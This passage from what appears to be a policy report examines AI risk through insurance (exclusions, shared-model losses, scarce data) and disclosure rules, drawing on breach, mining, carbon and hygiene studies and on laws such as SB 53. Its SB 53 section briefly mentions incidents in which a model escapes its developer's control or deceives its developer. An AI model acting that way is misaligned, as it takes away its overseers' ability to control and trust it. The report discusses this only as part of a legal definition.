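An exclusion makes the firm pay for the loss itself, which should restore its reason to be careful, but only if the firm can afford the loss. Suppose the $40,000 control in the premium example cuts the chance of a $10 million claim from 1% to 0.4%.

| Firm's position | Its gain from the control | Most that victims can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Insured, and the premium falls by the full saving | $20,000 | $10 million |
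| Insured, with a fixed premium | −$40,000 | $10 million |
| Excluded, worth $20 million | $20,000 | $10 million |
| Excluded, worth $3 million | −$22,000 | $3 million |

The larger firm adopts the control once its insurer excludes AI, and its victims still get their money. The smaller firm can't lose more than $3 million, so it doesn't adopt the control, and its victims go mostly unpaid. In this example, an exclusion leads a firm to adopt the control only if the firm is worth at least $6.7 million.

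The firm also has to know about the exclusion. Hinton's article and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) both suggest that many firms have not noticed the change. A firm that wrongly thinks it is insured will be as careless as one that is, but without the insurance to pay for its losses.

Exclusions this broad could even discourage some controls. If any link to AI can void a claim, a firm has a reason not to keep the logs that would reveal the link, and without logs it will have trouble finding its own mistakes.

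Some firms will respond by using less AI, which also reduces the harm. CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI in the United States. That seems overstated, because many firms already use AI and few seem to know whether their policies cover it. The claim may become more accurate if customers start to demand proof of AI insurance from their suppliers.

### Shared models

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. It should expect about $10 million in claims a year, and if the losses are independent, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than two years out of a thousand. If all the losses come from a flaw in one AI model that every firm uses, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The expected loss is the same, but $20 million in reserves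 would cover only 2% of the claims in that year.

AI is closer to the second case than insurers would like, since three developers supply over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a smaller version within one factory, where a badly adjusted AI inspection system passes a whole faulty production run, so one error leads to thousands of claims.

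Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude failures that start with the model's developer, at least for now. This would barely weaken the bank's incentives, because the bank can't fix the model and would still have a reason to check its output. But bank customers harmed by such a failure might have nobody to compensate them. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard contract limits its liability to what the buyer paid over the previous 12 months, and similar terms are common among developers.

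AI developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay five times that to settle a copyright lawsuit. Both companies have looked into creating their own insurance subsidiaries, known as captives. A captive can set money aside for victims, but it doesn't add an independent insurer that could demand better controls. For losses too large for any insurer, CSIS proposes a federal backstop like the one Congress created for terrorism insurance after the September 11 attacks.

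### Missing loss data

Even without shared models, insurers would struggle to set a fair price because they have little data on AI losses. Known losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada had to pay over its chatbot's bad advice to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so an average would mean little. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025, it acknowledged that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data".

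Underwriters may think too highly of their policyholders' AI controls. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different firms, and "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature". If underwriters do overrate a firm's controls, they will undercharge for its risk.

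More claims will bring more data, though perhaps not quickly enough. Trout and colleagues expect loss data to go out of date within months because AI systems change so fast, so they recommend testing the systems directly. They also want insurers to pool their data. Cyber insurers were slow to do this, and the large ones only set up a shared body for it in 2021.

Insurers may also prefer that nobody write down why a control failed, even when they want to know. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that a detailed report on a cyber incident can help the people suing the policyholder, and the insurer may have to pay if they win.

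## Disclosure: making risks and failures public

A disclosure rule requires a firm to tell outsiders about its risks or failures, but not to adopt any particular control. Such rules are fairly easy to pass, because legislators don't have to know which controls work. Whether the firm then becomes more careful depends on whether someone reads the disclosure and can respond in a way that matters to the firm.

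### Incidents, risks and controls

Firms can disclose past incidents, risks of future harm, or the controls they use. The table shows what each disclosure might look like at the invented bank.

| What the bank discloses | Example | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| An incident | Loan files leaked in March | Customers can block their credit or leave, regulators can investigate, and other banks can look for the same flaw |
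| A risk | The AI assistant could expose customer data | Investors can ask questions or sell their shares, and directors may ask why they hadn't heard about it |
| A control | Officers caught 95% of the errors that auditors planted in credit letters | Insurers and business customers can compare banks |

Suppose news of a leak would cost the bank $5 million in lost business, on top of the $5 million it already stands to lose. By the same investment formula, its best spending on protection rises from $216,000 to about $347,000. If the bank expects to hide four leaks out of five, the extra loss averages only $1 million, and its best spending is about $246,000. If customers would stay despite the news, having to disclose leaks doesn't change the bank's spending, but customers who hear about a leak can still protect themselves.

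A statement about risk is harder to act on because investors need to know whether this bank faces more risk than others. They can't learn that if every bank publishes the same sentence.

In theory, suppliers should disclose information about their controls even if no rule requires it. Suppose five suppliers offer AI assistants worth $100,000, $120,000, $140,000, $160,000 and $180,000 to a bank that can't tell them apart and will pay the average, $140,000. The two best suppliers gain by proving what their products are worth. The other three products are worth $120,000 on average, so the supplier of the $140,000 product now gains by proving its value too. The supplier of the $120,000 product then does the same, and only the worst supplier stays silent. But suppliers may stop disclosing before that point if proof is expensive, or if buyers can't check it or don't treat silence as a bad sign.

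### Breach notification laws

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring firms to tell people when their personal data had leaked. Every other state had followed by 2018. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the different adoption dates to measure the effect, comparing identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) across states between 2002 and 2009. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

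Breaches cause at most about 35% of identity thefts with a known source, so a 6.1% fall in thefts caused by breaches would reduce all identity theft by only about 2%. Later papers often quote the 6.1% as if it applied to all identity theft. The complaints don't show which thefts came from breaches, so the estimate relies on the assumption that the laws didn't affect the rest.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, looked at what each law required and compared states that adopted a provision with a weighted average of other states that had followed similar trends before adoption.

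| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Firms must notify state regulators | About −10% |
| The law also covers encrypted data | About −10% |
| Firms must notify customers, or customers can sue | About −3% to −5% |
| Firms must disclose even breaches they consider low-risk | About +5% |

Telling regulators seems to help more than telling customers alone, perhaps because a regulator can investigate the firm. The increase in the last row is odd. People who receive too many letters may start to ignore them. A letter could also prompt someone to notice and report a theft they would otherwise have missed. Reports would then rise even if thefts did not, and all four estimates would make the laws look somewhat less effective than they are.

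The laws could reduce identity theft by making firms more careful or by helping customers protect themselves. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, tested the effect on firms by tracking the age of the web server software at 213,810 American companies. Old software often has known security flaws, and the firms using it were more likely to suffer a breach. After California passed its law, firms based there used software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been. One of the study's estimates puts the difference at about ten days.

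That probably understates the effect a little, since the law also applied to firms elsewhere with Californian customers. Even so, Murciano-Goroff calls the impact modest. Firms seem to respond more to specific incentives. Murciano-Goroff cites Miller and Tucker, who found that firms encrypted more of their data in states that excused them from reporting the loss of encrypted data.

We can't simply count breaches before and after a law to see whether it worked. Romanosky and colleagues point out that many breaches become public only because the law requires disclosure, so a successful law can make breaches appear to increase. Studies of the laws' effect on breaches have reached opposite conclusions.

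### Whether customers and investors react

In September 2014 a journalist revealed that hackers had been stealing card numbers from Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain. The company later put the total at 56 million cards. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) used one large bank's debit card records from 302 Home Depot stores to see whether customers left. Of these stores, 188 had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles, and 114 did not. If customers had wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's, where switching was easy.

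They found no such difference, but the estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 15%. The estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The design also can't detect a loss of customers that affected both groups of stores equally. Still, Home Depot didn't mention lost customers when it warned investors about the costs of the breach.

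Investors may respond more than shoppers do. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* reports that the breach laws lowered companies' cost of equity (the return investors demand for holding their shares) and that firms became more likely to increase cybersecurity spending. This is consistent with the small change in server software, because a firm can spend more on security without updating its web server any sooner.

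### Mine safety and carbon emissions

The best evidence for disclosure comes from two rules that made companies repeat information that was already public. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and operate American mines have had to include safety violations and deaths in their regular financial reports. According to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), they must also file a separate notice when they receive certain safety orders.

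The government's mine safety agency already published these records on its website, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) could measure the effect of also putting them in financial reports. They compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that citations for safety violations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9%.

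The disclosures seem to have worked mainly by reaching investors. When a company reported an order about imminent danger in an SEC filing, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. The fall in productivity suggests that mines made real changes, since better paperwork alone would be unlikely to slow mining.

In 2013 the UK began requiring listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Under the EU's emissions trading system, most large plants already had to report verified emissions to a public register, but readers had to add up the plants' emissions to get a company's total. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, calculated these totals for UK companies and for listed companies in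 other European countries. The UK companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

Over two-thirds of the UK companies had already given some emissions data to a voluntary project, so the new rule had an effect even on companies that were not secretive. Companies with many plants, sectors and foreign operations cut their emissions less. The same law required other environmental reporting, which may have contributed to the cuts. Downar and colleagues could not check whether companies moved emissions to plants outside Europe.

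*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimates that the same law cut emissions by about 16%. It relies on figures that companies volunteered and on outside estimates, so the 8% estimate from verified data is safer to use.

### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County began putting hygiene grades of A, B or C in restaurant windows in January 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Almost 30 places, including New York City and South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people had cited the 20% figure in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

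Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found a different explanation. Southern California had suffered a huge salmonella outbreak in the years before the grades, and admissions were falling as it ended. The original method produced the same apparent effect for nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result for the comparison with the rest of California but accepted that it was not statistically significant for the comparison with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that restaurants in neighboring counties might have improved too. That is possible, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation.

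Ho and colleagues challenged only the finding about illness and did not re-examine the original findings that inspection scores rose and that customers preferred cleaner restaurants. Other evidence also suggests that diners respond to hygiene information if they see it when choosing a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in San Francisco in which the review website Yelp posted hygiene scores. Intended purchases at restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to others, and a prominent warning on the worst restaurants led to a further 9% fall.

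The scores may not mean much, though. *Fudging the Nudge*, by Daniel Ho, examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. According to the website Transparency Policy, Ho found problems including inconsistent scoring by New York inspectors and grade inflation in San Diego, which makes an A less informative.

### Self-reported pollution

The US Toxics Release Inventory, which began in the late 1980s, requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release. Romanosky and colleagues cite two studies of its effects. Hamilton found that the affected companies lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock market value when the inventory was first published, and Konar and Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions the most.

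Companies reported those cuts themselves, and air monitors did not always confirm them. Researchers also looked for signs of invented numbers using Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many natural data sets start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. Monitor readings for lead and nitric acid fitted this pattern, but factories' own reports for those chemicals did not. Reporting may have become more honest or more careful since then. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that figures for lead became more accurate over time. A later test of the inventory's data found no widespread signs of errors or manipulation.

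The inventory probably reduced pollution, but nobody can be sure how much of the reported fall was real. The rule also took effect nationwide at once, so there is no obvious comparison group.

### Why some disclosure rules work better

The mining and carbon rules had advantages over the letters firms send after a breach. Inspectors wrote the citations and outsiders verified the emissions, so companies could not easily improve their numbers by reporting them differently. Investors could compare one company's injuries or tonnes of carbon with another's. The numbers also appeared in documents that investors already read, while they could still sell their shares.

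Verified data also make success easier to prove, so this comparison may be slightly unfair to other rules. A rule based on vague or unchecked statements could change behavior in ways no one can measure. But such statements also make it easier for firms to look better without changing anything.

Most AI risk disclosure has none of these advantages. Under UK guidance, companies should be specific about their main risks, but Jaworski and Sutton note that the guidance is not mandatory, and few annual reports are specific about AI. Saeri and colleagues recommend that every company report on a standard set of AI risks and on those that matter most in its sector, and say which precaution addresses which risk. In their sample, 85% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

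### Boilerplate, concealment and lawyers

A company can hide a known failure behind a general warning. In October 2024 the IT company Unisys agreed to pay a $4 million penalty after the SEC found that the company had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that hackers had already broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data. An investor could not have told from Unisys's report that it had been hacked.

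Other companies conceal incidents outright. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, disguised the payment as a reward for finding a flaw, and did not disclose the breach publicly for a year. It later paid American states $148 million in a settlement, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, over the cover-up. Penalties on that scale should make firms more willing to disclose incidents, but only if they expect concealed ones to be discovered.

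Lawyers can keep information from the firm's own staff as well as from the public. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyber incidents. They found that lawyers often run the investigation after a breach, because communications with lawyers are easier to keep out of court. The lawyers may tell investigators to write no report or to leave out recommendations. This protects the firm in a lawsuit but makes it more likely to repeat the mistake. Liability has this side effect even though it otherwise gives firms a reason to be careful.

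### The SEC's cyber-incident rule

Since December 2023, American listed companies have had to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. They must also describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk and how the board oversees it.

Companies often disclosed little in their early filings. In January 2024, for example, Microsoft reported that a state-backed group had read executives' emails but that the attack had not had a material impact on its operations. Many companies reported incidents they did not consider material, so an SEC official asked them to use a different section of the form for those incidents. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed the first year's filings and found that fewer than 10% described the incident's material impact.

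Companies that report early may not yet know how bad an incident is, so some vagueness is unavoidable. They also have a reason to over-report, because the SEC may punish them for staying silent but is unlikely to punish an unnecessary filing. If investors get used to filings about trivial incidents, they may miss an important one.

Criminals can also exploit a reporting rule. In November 2023, before the deadline took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had failed to report the gang's attack on it. Banking groups asked the SEC in 2025 to repeal the incident rule, partly because it gives attackers this leverage.

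No study of this rule seems to be as good as the one on mine safety, so the rule's effect on security is unknown. The rule would also miss many AI failures. If the bank's assistant made up figures in credit letters, the bank would have no cyber incident to report, because nobody would have broken into its systems.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on 100 questions about what they make public, such as the data they train on, the computing power they use and the risks they test for. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024 and then fell to about 40 in December 2025.

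Most of that fall came from a change in which developers the researchers scored. The 2025 edition dropped five developers that had averaged 63 and added four (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged 22. The nine developers in both editions fell only from an average of 55 to 49:

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
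| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

The researchers also replaced many of the questions, so even the six-point fall may not mean that these developers became more secretive. The growing spread is more interesting, because the top three all sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments ask for such disclosures, while a low score doesn't seem to drive many users away from a popular consumer chatbot. Most people choosing a chatbot evidently don't assume the worst about a silent developer, as the buyers did in the example of the five suppliers.

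A high score also isn't evidence of safety, since a developer could earn points by publishing alarming test results. A careful developer could lose points for not disclosing its training data.

### Reporting rules for AI developers

Developers of the most capable models now have some legal duties to disclose. The table shows the main rules and one voluntary scheme as of December 2026.

| Rule | What developers publish | What they report privately | Start |
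|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request, and serious incidents involving the most capable models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
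| OECD reporting framework | Answers to a questionnaire | Nothing | February 2025 (voluntary) |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include a model causing death or injury after escaping its developer's control, or deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely, but not a chatbot making up figures in credit letters.

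These incident reports are confidential. The state will publish only anonymous summaries, the first of which is not due until 2027, so the public does not yet know how many incidents developers have reported. Confidential reports can still be useful, since Kesari found that telling regulators about data breaches worked better than telling customers alone, but regulators have to be able to understand and act on them. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small, at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer subject to the main duties.

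The public frameworks already let outsiders check whether developers keep their promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework seemed to require. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. Because the law makes a broken promise a legal violation and not just an embarrassment, it gives developers a reason to keep their promises but also a reason to write them vaguely.

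Saeri and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act mostly requires notices to people who are using AI and documents for regulators, and that it doesn't make companies report publicly on the AI risks they face or create. Developers have until August 2027 to publish training summaries for models already on the market in August 2025.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the voluntary reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The first 20 reports came from companies such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms. They describe how each company tests its models, protects them from theft and assigns responsibility for risk. The companies answer the same questions, so their reports are somewhat comparable, but Saeri and colleagues call the scheme "self-attested and unverified", much like the early Toxics Release Inventory, except that companies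 have no legal duty to report. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could check some of these claims.

### A disclosure rule for companies that use AI

Unlike those rules, a law that New York City began to enforce in July 2023 is meant to show job applicants whether an employer's hiring tool is biased. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish the results and notify applicants.

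Researchers checked the websites of 391 employers about six months later and found only 18 audits and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only if the tool largely replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer whose audit shows bias can avoid publishing it by deciding that the law doesn't apply.

The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. This rule requires comparable numbers and an independent check, as the mining and carbon rules did, but firms can opt out and have little reason to fear being caught.

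### Exaggerated claims about AI

Regulators can also punish false disclosures. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers in the Philippines made by hand.

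Most of these cases concern what an AI product can do, but a few come closer to claims about controls. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its medical software made severe errors less than once in 100,000 times. The state said that figure was probably inaccurate. Three months later the FTC acted against IntelliVision for claiming, without enough evidence, that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias.

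Such cases make it riskier for firms to claim controls they don't have, which should make the claims they still make somewhat more believable. They can also discourage honest firms from making specific claims. A bank could be sued if it publishes the share of planted errors its officers catch and the figure turns out to be wrong, but it is fairly safe saying that it "takes AI risk seriously."

### Incident databases

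The AI Incident Database relies largely on news stories and volunteers, so it includes many deepfake scams and few quiet mistakes inside companies. Journalists are also paying more attention to AI, so the rise in recorded incidents is a poor measure of how often AI fails.

American aviation has a better way to collect reports of failures that never make the news. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not punish airlines or pilots. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. NASA removes the names and publishes what happened so that other pilots can learn from it. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, but if a clerk reports a failure of the bank's AI assistant, the database cannot stop the bank from disciplining the clerk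 for using it carelessly.
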